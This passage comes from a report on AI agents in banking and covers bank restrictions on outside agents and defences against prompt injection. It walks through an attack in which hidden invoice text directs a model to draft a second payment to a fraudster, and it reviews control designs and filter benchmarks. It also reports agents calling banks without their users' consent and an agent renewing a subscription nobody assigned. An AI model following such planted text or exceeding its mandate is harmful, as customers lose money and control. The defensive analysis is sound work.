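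At the example bank, such an agent would arrive at hop 1 with a valid login, and the identity service would issue it the customer's token. The ownership check would confine it to that customer's accounts, and the caps would limit how much it could spend through the assistant. But it could press the approval button at hop 8, and the bank would record that the customer had agreed.

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* states that an agent with the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

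#### What the reports establish

Mills also reports, from unnamed sources, that some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. This is the least certain part of the story, since a bank that doesn't know what a customer asked for can hardly be sure that the agent did more than that. One executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent at all.

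Nobody has established that customers lost money. Mills told CBS News that the agents weren't hacking accounts or draining funds. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed losses in the Axios and Reuters reports. Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But some of the best-known consumer agents had been available for only a few weeks, so the lack of reported losses is weak evidence about long-term risk.

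#### What the banks have done

National Law Review lists four firms that acted between 13 and 20 October 2026. Three blocked agents, while Wells Fargo changed its terms instead.

| Firm | Restriction | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not log in with a customer's password | Read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Meta's assistant Muse | Developing connections that cannot move money |
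| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | From 24 November, treats an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer | Use of agents at the customer's own risk |

The number of blocks appears small so far. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company blocks 10 to 20 a week, which he called "not many" (*US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, carried by Dunya News, 2026).

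JPMorgan has also changed its terms so that, from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access to a Chase account will be treated as having authorised everything the agent does. Such terms move the risk to the customer without reducing it, and they may not settle every dispute. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that giving an agent access to an account is different from approving each of its actions, and that responsibility for a loss would also depend on the law and the circumstances.

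#### Customer choice and read-only access

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to treating these agents as intruders. CBS News reports that he distinguished agents that a customer has authorised from rogue agents that could amount to a cyberattack, and said most of the activity in the Axios story came from authorised agents. He thinks banks should support authorised agents, and suggests read-only access for banks that want to limit them.

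The argument for customer choice is stronger because banks have a commercial reason to resist. National Law Review cites a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could automatically move savings from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, annual interest would rise from $10 to between $330 and $500. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. An agent that did this well would be serving its customer. The security problem remains, however, and Sacks himself calls full access with a customer's password a different category of risk.

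Read-only access is a sensible compromise for customers who want advice about their spending. Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other apps, already provides it to several AI assistants. According to The Paypers' *Plaid launches Agent Detection for AI agents*, the customer authorises access without giving the app a password, and the data travels through bank-approved APIs. But Mother Jones reports that many users give their bank login to Plaid itself.

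Schwab plans to connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol. IBTimes UK points out that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to enforce that limit through the permissions it sets.

Read-only access doesn't remove the risk of injection. An instruction planted in a payment reference reaches an outside agent along with the rest of the transaction history, and the bank can't control what other tools that agent has. An agent that can also send email could leak the customer's transactions without moving money.

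It also doesn't satisfy a customer who wants an agent to pay the gas bill. For such customers, National Law Review suggests that banks consider an official route with separate permissions and limits for each agent. The example bank could build one from the delegated tokens it already needs. A token that names both the customer and the outside agent would let the bank set a lower payment cap for that agent, record its actions separately and cancel its access without changing the customer's password. The bank could then also require the customer to approve payments through a login the agent doesn't have.

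American banks don't yet know what the law will require of such a route. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on sharing account data would have required them to give authorised third parties access free of charge, but a federal court blocked its enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. It is still undecided whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative.

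## Keeping untrusted text away from consequential actions

Even with permissions and caps, the doctored invoice can still produce a draft payment to the fraudster. To prevent this, the bank has to control which text can influence which action.

David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A plumber has no right to draft payments from the customer's account, so a model that has just read the plumber's invoice shouldn't have that right either. Taken literally, the rule would ban models from drafting payments based on invoices, so researchers have looked for designs that keep such features while giving the untrusted text as little influence as possible.

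### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a looser rule, under which an agent may have at most two of three listed properties in one session.

- A: the agent processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act alone. Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

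The example assistant has A because it reads invoices and payment references, and B because it reads balances. It has C only under supervision, since the customer must approve each payment at hop 8. It complies with the rule as long as it has no other way to send data out, such as the automatic image loading that EchoLeak exploited. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, likewise explains that when an agent drafts messages to customers, approval before sending doesn't undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or block other permitted ways to send data out.

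The bank could also do without the approval step by giving up one property.

| Property given up | How the assistant would handle the plumber's invoice | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It refuses uploads and never sees payment references | Paying from an invoice |
| B | It reads the invoice in a session with no access to accounts | Checking what is left after rent |
| C | It explains the invoice and the balance | Having the payment filled in |

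Meta also lets an agent change its combination during a session. For example, an agent could search the web first, then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. The connection has to stay off because the web text remains in the model's input.

The rule is quick to apply in a design review, but coarse. A payment to the customer's landlord and a payment to a stranger both count as C, although only the payment to the stranger is likely to be fraud.

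### Choosing the action before reading the text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

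#### Selecting from fixed actions

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. At the example bank, a customer might type, "I've lost my card." The model picks "freeze card", ordinary code freezes the card, and the app displays a message the bank's staff wrote in advance. The result never goes back to the model.

In this design, an invoice can't inject instructions because the model never reads it. A hostile chat message can at worst select an action already on the list. The design suits tasks like freezing cards and finding statements, but it can't be used to work out whether a customer has enough money left after rent.

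#### Planning before reading

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent use several tools and read their results. The model lists its tool calls after reading the user's request and before reading anything else, and the application blocks any call that isn't on the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. It can still change the contents of the email, which the plan leaves open.

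#### Quarantining the reader

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and asks for the invoice's account number.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns a number.
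3. Ordinary code stores the number under a name such as PAYEE_ACCOUNT and gives the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model writes a tool call that proposes a payment to PAYEE_ACCOUNT.
5. Ordinary code replaces the name with the number and runs the call.

A hidden instruction in the invoice can manipulate the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return a value. Code can also restrict the value's form, for example by accepting only eight digits. The value then cannot contain an instruction, but it may still be a number the fraudster supplied.

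Two of the other patterns limit how far malicious text can spread. With map-reduce, a separate model call handles each document and returns something as small as a yes or no. If a customer uploaded twelve files and asked which were invoices, a malicious file could affect only its own classification. Context minimisation removes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest it for a car dealer's chatbot, where a customer's message might otherwise cause the model to quote a large discount.

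### CaMeL and the origin of each value

In the remaining pattern, the model writes a complete program instead of a list of calls. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines this pattern with provenance tracking, which records where each value came from.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the quarantined model extracts it.
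3. The interpreter labels each value with its source. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each sensitive tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy and either runs the call or refuses it.

CaMeL's labels let a policy consider a value's origin and use as well as its content, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes. A filter can't distinguish eight digits that a customer typed from the same eight digits in an invoice, but CaMeL gives them different labels.

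#### How many tasks it completes

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) re-ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated agent tasks and attacks. They also built a successor, Randori. Each agent attempted 16 tasks three times. The table shows results for the two models they tested with both systems.

| Agent | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
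|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

The policy checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. They prevented few attacks because keeping the planner away from untrusted text had already stopped nearly all of them. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan to summarise transactions has no payment call to hijack. The other 47 combinations are a better test of provenance tracking.

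The figures are rough because there were only 16 different tasks. CaMeL's completion rate when checks were on was 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 64%. Some of CaMeL's attack runs never finished, so its attack column covers fewer than the planned 864 runs.

*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of AgentDojo tasks. An adapted version of CaMeL's released code blocked all 629 attacks, but when there was no attacker it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Both sets of figures come from researchers promoting a rival design, who had less reason than CaMeL's developers to make it perform well. Still, in both sets of tests, CaMeL was very hard to attack and failed most ordinary tasks when its policies were on.

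#### Gaps in the tracking

A label helps only if the program preserves it through every operation. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the result counted as trusted. They also found that CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, even though leaving it unchanged can also leak a secret, such as whether a balance is above some threshold. Another leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which the system doesn't track. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

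Randori runs its whole loop inside an interpreter. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the interpreter's rules correct. The proof covers leaks of secret data under stated assumptions. It also depends on the bank labeling its sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with checks on partly because its planner can endorse a value. Before reading an untrusted file, the planner can declare that it will accept a particular value from that file for a particular use. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, completed tasks fell from 31 to 26 on MiMo-v2.5 and from 36 to 30 on another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

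#### Checking the effect as well as the source

Another system, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks each tool call just before it runs. It traces where the call's values came from, works out what the call would do, and compares that effect with what the logged-in user's request authorises. Nothing the model writes can extend this authority.

OpenAI describes a mistake that involves no attacker but that such a check should still catch. An agent processing invoices finds that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts.

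Across eight sets of security tests, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below an unprotected agent's, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's. However, the tested version could restore calls that the tracing step had blocked, so Li and colleagues' formal guarantee about separating untrusted text from actions doesn't apply to it. Most of the security gain came from checking effects. The search for copied secrets also misses any that the model paraphrases, translates or splits up.

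This suggests that the example bank should start by stating precisely what a request authorises. "Pay this invoice" authorises one payment from one account, but it is less clear about who should receive the money.

### The doctored invoice in three agents

Suppose the customer has £1,900 in the account and owes £1,100 in rent, which leaves £800. The plumber's bill is £240, and the plumber's real account number ends in 4417. A fraudster has intercepted the invoice, changed the printed account number to one ending in 9032, and added instructions in white text on the white background for the model to draft a second payment of £500 to that account.

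#### A simple agent

When the simple agent reads the invoice, the invoice's text joins the customer's request in the model's input. If the model follows the hidden text, it drafts both payments, which total £740, less than the £800 available. The model could also copy details of the customer's other transactions into a payment reference, which the fraudster would read when the money arrived.

The model may well ignore the hidden text, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the planted review in TicketOracle. Even if it does, it will still draft a £240 payment to the account ending in 9032, because the customer asked it to pay the invoice and the invoice lists that account.

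#### A plan-first agent

The plan-first agent reads only the customer's message and commits to four calls:

1. Read the uploaded document.
2. Fetch the balance and recent transactions.
3. Look up the limit for new payees.
4. Propose one payment if enough is left after rent.

The application then opens the invoice. A second payment would need a fifth call, so the application blocks it. The account number ending in 9032 goes into the fourth call as planned, and the customer receives a draft payment to the fraudster. A quarantined model wouldn't prevent this, because it would correctly extract the number printed on the page.

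The invoice also supplies the amount, which determines whether the condition in the fourth call is met, so untrusted text can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates a related weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice fooled the agent, and checking the page's underlying code caught only some versions of it.

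#### An agent that tracks provenance

This agent follows the same plan but labels each value with its source. The balance comes from the bank's ledger, while the account number, the payee's name and the amount come from an uploaded document. The bank's policy requires a payee's account number to come from the customer or the customer's saved payees, so the interpreter does not propose a payment to the account ending in 9032.

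If the customer has paid this plumber before, ordinary code finds the saved account ending in 4417 and shows the customer that the invoice gives a different one. If not, the bank has no saved account to compare with the invoice. The app can then show that the account number comes only from the invoice and suggest confirming it by phone, using a phone number from another source.

| What the planted text tries to change | Simple agent | Plan-first agent | Provenance-tracking agent |
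|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second payment | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Put private details in the payment reference | Possible | Possible unless the plan fixes the reference | Blocked if the policy covers references |
| Change the account number | Possible | Possible | Stopped for a decision by the customer |
| Change the amount | Possible | Possible | Possible unless the policy covers amounts |

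An honest invoice from a new plumber would get the same response as the fraudulent one, because the label records who supplied the number, not whether it is right.

Randori's only two failures involved almost this case. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file in advance, so it paid. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the agent also can't complete the task when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they aim to stop.

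Labels can also be wrong from the start. If the customer copies the invoice's text into the chat, the application will probably label the fraudster's number as coming from the customer. A developer might also mark transaction records as trusted because they come from the bank's database, even though strangers wrote the payment references in them. The bank therefore needs to label each field in a record separately.

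### What the approval screen has to show

Every version of the invoice case that can still go wrong ends with the customer deciding. OpenAI advises showing a reviewer the proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination. A request to approve "the payments tool" is not enough. For the plumber's invoice, the screen should show:

- the amount, the date and the account the money will leave
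- the payee's name and full account number, and whether the customer has paid that account before
- the source of the account number, such as "from the document you uploaded"
- any difference from a saved payee with the same name
- the full payment reference

The bank's payments system should generate the approval screen from the stored draft, because the model has usually read the invoice by this stage and a fraudster's text could influence anything it writes. The model could describe the payment as "your usual plumber, £240" when the draft contains a different account number. The approval should also apply only to the exact draft on the screen, so the payments API should reject it if any field changes afterwards.

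Some of the displayed text still comes from outsiders. A fraudster could choose a payee name such as "Verified by your bank", so the screen should limit the length of payee names and keep them visibly separate from the bank's own messages. The chat above the screen can also mislead. If the model has just said that the plumber recently changed banks, a warning about a new account may seem to repeat what the customer already knows. The bank could replace the model's text with a fixed message whenever the policy stops a payment.

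Comparing the screen with the invoice would expose the hidden second payment, because the invoice asks for only £240. But the false account number appears in both places, so it would look correct. Asking the customer to type the last four digits doesn't help if they copy them from the invoice. The customer needs to check the account number against a source the fraudster doesn't control, such as a saved payee or a call to a phone number they already had.

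#### Why routine approval gets weaker

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They cite research that users stop reading prompts they find annoying and that people without expertise often rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Meta also says its rule can fail when users confirm actions blindly. None of these sources gives an error rate for payment screens, so the bank would have to measure its own.

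Fraud is rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose customers approve 10,000 assistant-drafted payments a day and five are fraudulent. Most customers would never see a fraudulent draft, and those who tapped "approve" without reading would almost always be right.

The bank can use provenance to show a strong warning only on the drafts that need it. A payment to a saved payee, for an amount the customer typed, could need a single tap on a plain screen. A new account number from an uploaded document could bring up a strong warning that asks how the customer checked the number. If that warning appeared on every payment, customers would soon tap through it as they do the plain screen.

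Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to find actions much harder to review by voice than on a computer screen. A bank that accepts spoken payment requests should therefore still ask for approval on a screen, as Starling does.

A second model could review drafts before the customer sees them and flag odd ones. OpenAI treats these reviews as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

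### Costs in flexibility, delay and engineering

A plan made in advance can't adapt to what the agent finds. If the upload contains two invoices, or a refund, the plan for one payment no longer fits. The agent could make a new plan after reading the document, but the document could then influence the plan. The safer choice is to stop and ask the customer for new instructions, which takes longer and will annoy some customers.

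Mistakes in the model's code cause similar trouble, because an error message can contain untrusted text. Randori deals with this by having the model test and correct its program on a simulated account with harmless data, then run the finished version once on the real account. The bank would have to build and maintain that simulation.

Developers also have to describe every tool more fully. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's planner writes code to handle the result before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, found that the agents needed a full description of each tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. It describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job. For a bank, writing the policies is probably more work, since somebody has to decide which sources may supply each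 value in each sensitive call and revise those decisions when tools change.

The extra model calls add expense and delay. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that its version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with an extra layer of cross-checks. A version based on Fides, a similar design, added 29.6 times the unprotected agent's token count because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step. These agents worked through screenshots, so the figures for a bank assistant could be quite different. If the 1.88 ratio held, the plumber's invoice would take 47,000 input tokens instead of 25,000. The customer would probably also wait longer, though the delay can't be calculated from token counts alone.

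The bank can reserve the most demanding design for the tasks that need it. It could use fixed actions for card freezes and provenance tracking for payments. The ordinary agent loop could still handle questions about fees, because there the model reads only the bank's own documents and can't change anything.

### False facts in an answer

All these designs protect the agent's actions, but some harm requires no action. If the customer asks for a summary of a loan agreement, the quarantined model has to read the agreement. Text hidden in it could lead the model to leave out an early repayment fee or report the wrong interest rate. The application would pass the false summary to the customer without breaking any rule about tool calls, and the customer might sign the agreement.

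Restricting the form of the answer doesn't solve this, as Snyk's credit-rating demonstration showed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit in their design for screening CVs, where a candidate can trick the quarantined model into reporting too many years of experience.

They suggest showing users which passages support an answer, though they caution that these references are hard to make reliable and that users may ignore them. For the loan agreement, ordinary code could check that a quoted passage appears in the document and display the original page beside the summary. That would help a customer catch a wrong interest rate. A missing fee is harder to catch because the summary contains no sentence about it.

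## Choosing and tuning filters that read meaning

A semantic filter, which vendors also call an AI firewall or guardrail, is a classifier or a second language model that evaluates the meaning of prompts or answers. It checks for text meant to manipulate the model, whereas narrow tools and provenance labels only limit what a hostile document can do. It could catch the hidden line in the plumber's invoice that asks for a second payment. It would have little evidence of fraud if the fraudster had changed only the printed account number, because the invoice would then read like any other.

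### How the filters work

The simplest of these filters is a small classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. It scores each new text, and the application acts if the score crosses a threshold. For example, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, combined attacks from a prompt-hacking contest with an equal number of harmless sentences from Wikipedia passages. Attacks are easier to tell from harmless text in that mix than they would be at a bank, where a customer might write, "Forget the transfer I asked for and pay the gas bill." Wikipedia contains hardly any sentences like that.

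Some filters compare new text with a store of known attacks. They convert both to embeddings and raise an alert if the new text is close enough to a stored attack. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, this method caught every undisguised attack that told the model to ignore its instructions, because the store held many similar ones. It caught only 56% to 72% of simple attacks with altered spelling, but adding examples of these to one tool's store raised that tool's rate to 99.7%.

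A second language model can also act as a judge, rating how likely a text is to be an attack. The judge needs no training data of its own, but it has to read the attacker's text, which can mislead it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* found that extra text in an attack could make the judge in Rebuff, an open-source filter, score a harmless sentence instead of the attack. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o did not help, because the fault lay in how Rebuff assembled the judge's input. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* warns more generally that a sophisticated prompt can fool both the filter and the application behind it.

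Classifiers and judges can also check retrieved text. At the example bank, this has to happen at hop 6, where invoices and payment references first reach the application as text. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false alarm rates for several detectors on long texts, and much lower rates for its own method. That method examines a language model's internal state as the model reads. A bank that rents its model probably can't see that state, so it would have to run a second model itself to use this method.

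Scoring a document sentence by sentence makes a filter less likely to miss a short hidden instruction, but each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. LLM Guard, another open-source filter, wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless prompts when it scored each one whole and 15.7% when it split them into sentences.

Output checks look for personal data, leaked instructions or unsafe markup in an answer. Ordinary code can do much of this without judging meaning. It can remove scripts and image links, and compare every account number in the answer with those the customer is authorized to see. A classifier is more useful for content with no fixed format, such as abuse or investment advice the bank isn't allowed to give.

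| Check | Where it runs | What it can examine | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on messages | Hop 1 at the gateway, or hop 2 in the application | The customer's words | One quick check per message |
| Check on retrieved text | Hop 6, before the text joins the input | Invoices, payment references, policy pages | One check per tool result |
| Second model as judge | Hop 3 for inputs, hop 4 for tool calls | The whole conversation, if the bank sends it | An extra model call each time |
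| Output check | Before hop 7 | The answer | A wait before the customer sees any text |

A filter's advertised features may not work with default settings. Rebuff and a third open-source filter, Vigil, can plant a random "canary" string in the system prompt and raise an alert if the string appears in an answer. By default, this check caught almost none of the 11,000 attacks in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, all of which tried to extract the system prompt. After the researchers added an instruction to the prompt on how to treat the string, Rebuff's version caught 41% to 94% of attacks, depending on their type.

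#### Delay and cost in the loop

The plumber's invoice would need six checks: one on the customer's message, four on tool results and one on the closing answer. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) measured an average of 0.066 seconds per prompt for Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, and 1.59 seconds for LLM Guard. Six checks in a row would take about 0.4 seconds with Lakera Guard and 9.5 seconds with LLM Guard. The application can hide some of this delay by running the filter alongside the model, as long as it waits for the filter's verdict before running a tool call or showing an answer.

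A judge that reads the entire input on every pass processes about as much text as the assistant does. For the plumber's invoice, that would add roughly 25,000 tokens to the original 25,000. Checking only the new text would add about 2,000 tokens for the four tool results, plus the judge's own instructions. But the judge then can't connect parts of an attack spread over several messages, such as the request for the elderly neighbor's account.

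### What WAF vendors sell

Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes a paid add-on, formerly called Firewall for AI, that runs inside the company's WAF. It scans incoming requests for prompt injection, personal data and unwanted topics, and the customer writes WAF rules that act on the results. The add-on handles only JSON requests, so it would not read the photographed invoice at hop 1.

The add-on first has to find the prompt within the request. If it doesn't recognise the format, it scans everything. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) acknowledges that this can cause false alarms. For example, a customer's name in a separate field could trigger the check for personal data. The company said customers would soon be able to specify where the prompt is.

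A low injection score indicates a likely attack, but according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means the filter did not score the request. A rule that blocks requests that score below 20 would therefore let unscored requests through, so the bank needs a separate rule for them.

Akamai advertises that its *Firewall for AI* checks both prompts and responses. The filter can run at the edge of Akamai's network or through an API that the bank's application calls. The API could in principle also check text at hop 6, if the bank's developers send that text to it. Akamai says the product is designed for low latency but gives no figure.

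These pages show what the vendors offer, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks the products stop. A bank therefore needs independent tests and trials on its own traffic.

### Why the same filter scores well in one test and badly in another

Palit and Woods found 13 security tools for language models but could test only seven, because most owners of commercial products did not take part. They used 379 attack prompts and 121 harmless ones, written for four applications, including a personal finance chatbot with access to banking details. The table gives results without the applications' system prompts and includes GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a judge for comparison.

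| Tool | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 93.9% | 43.8% | 0.35 |
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | 29.33 |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 2.94 |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.066 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.349 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 0.25 |
| LangKit, similarity scanner | 21.8% | 9.9% | 0.035 |

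GPT-3.5 had the highest accuracy in this test, at 84.8%, even though it flagged nearly half the harmless prompts. Accuracy is misleading here because three quarters of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8%. A buyer should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

Small differences in the false alarm column mean little. Lakera Guard and Azure Prompt Shield, for example, differ by one harmless prompt out of 121. The researchers also wrote 30 of the harmless prompts to resemble attacks, so ordinary customers would probably set off fewer alarms. Adding the system prompts changed the results considerably. Lakera Guard then caught 70.9% of attacks but flagged 14.0% of harmless prompts.

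*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* compared three of the same tools on its 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with much better results.

| Tool | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0.0% |

All of the attacks tried to extract the system prompt, so they were narrower than those of Palit and Woods. The researchers also chose some thresholds using the same data on which they reported results, and they calculated Rebuff's figures assuming two repairs that they proposed.

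The choice of judge matters too. That part of Rebuff flagged 49.9% of harmless prompts with GPT-3.5 as its judge, but only 2.1% with GPT-4o. Palit and Woods used GPT-3.5 wherever a tool needed a model, which probably explains much of Rebuff's 68%.

Both comparisons used old models, and some vendors were already updating their filters daily or weekly, so neither ranking is a sound basis for a purchase in late 2026. The large gap between the two sets of results is a good reason to test a filter with the bank's own attack scenarios and real customer messages.

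### Exact checks on the answer

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report a test in which a filter on answers did better than one on prompts. They put three secrets in an assistant's system prompt and tested nine setups, one of which had no protection. An automated attacker sent more than 20,000 messages and used the replies to improve later attempts.

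One version screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a second model that judged them. It leaked the secrets in round 39, with ten messages to a round. In another version, ordinary code compared each answer with the system prompt and blocked any that repeated part of it. In repeated runs with this check, alone or combined with other defences, the researchers found no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

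The zero is partly due to how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. Their scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets, the assistant's name or runs of words from the system prompt, which is nearly the same test the filter applied. As they acknowledge, an answer that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends its services. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that untested defences fail.

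The mechanism is still useful where the bank can list exactly what an answer may contain. Ordinary code could block any account number that doesn't belong to the customer or one of their payees. Another customer's balance is harder to catch, because an amount such as "£412.60" doesn't identify the account holder.

### Losing legitimate text

Legitimate documents are full of instructions. Every invoice is an instruction to pay, and many include a line such as "Ignore our previous invoice." If a filter deletes that line, the customer could pay twice.

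*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss in 48 combinations of models, settings and defences. In one of its 1,168 examples, the model is asked to list the universities in a document, and the researchers have inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" into the document. A model that answers "California" has followed the inserted text. A model that adds Stanford to its list has treated the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't follow the text, and fidelity is the share in which it didn't ignore it.

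Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign, a form of training against injection, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. The 71.0% figure overstates fidelity, because refusals and incoherent answers don't count as ignoring the text. In a separate test with 252 simulated tool tasks, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash followed none of the inserted instructions, but their fidelity was between 53.2% and 72.6%.

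SecAlign and the other defences in this study change the model itself, so the figures don't measure the error rate of a separate filter. But they show that counting only successful attacks can hide damage to ordinary work. Additional training on examples that rewarded keeping the text as data reduced this damage in one SecAlign model, which ignored inserted text in 16.8% of editing tasks instead of 53.5% and still followed it in fewer than 1%.

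### One million messages a day

Suppose a bank's assistant receives one million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks. The bank buys a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Each day, the filter catches 95 attacks, misses five, and raises 9,999 false alerts. Of the 10,094 total alerts, 0.94% are real. Spending one minute on each alert would take staff about 168 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

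The same difficulty, known as the base-rate problem, arose with the WAF's false alarms. Because of it, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Its own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, while the best earlier detector caught 9.4%.

The next table applies rates from different tests to the same million messages. The first two rows show the classifier in Vigil at two thresholds.

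| Filter and setting | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil's classifier, threshold 0.98 | 98.6% | 5.0% | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Vigil's classifier, threshold 0.999 | 96.8% | 1.4% | 97 | 13,999 | 0.7% |
| The filter in the example | 95.0% | 1.0% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| PromptShield's detector | 65.3% | 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |

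Raising the threshold on Vigil's classifier is well worth it because it removes about 36,000 false alerts and only two true ones. Reducing false alerts further may mean missing more attacks. PromptShield's detector produces a tenth as many false alerts as the example filter, but it misses 35 attacks, compared with the filter's five. PromptShield's test left out tool calls and longer conversations, and it treated ordinary chat as harmless because users are unlikely to attack themselves. A bank can't assume that, since a customer may attack the assistant to reach someone else's records.

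A filter that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. Vigil as a whole flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, but with a sample of that size, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. At a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean 3,000 false alerts.

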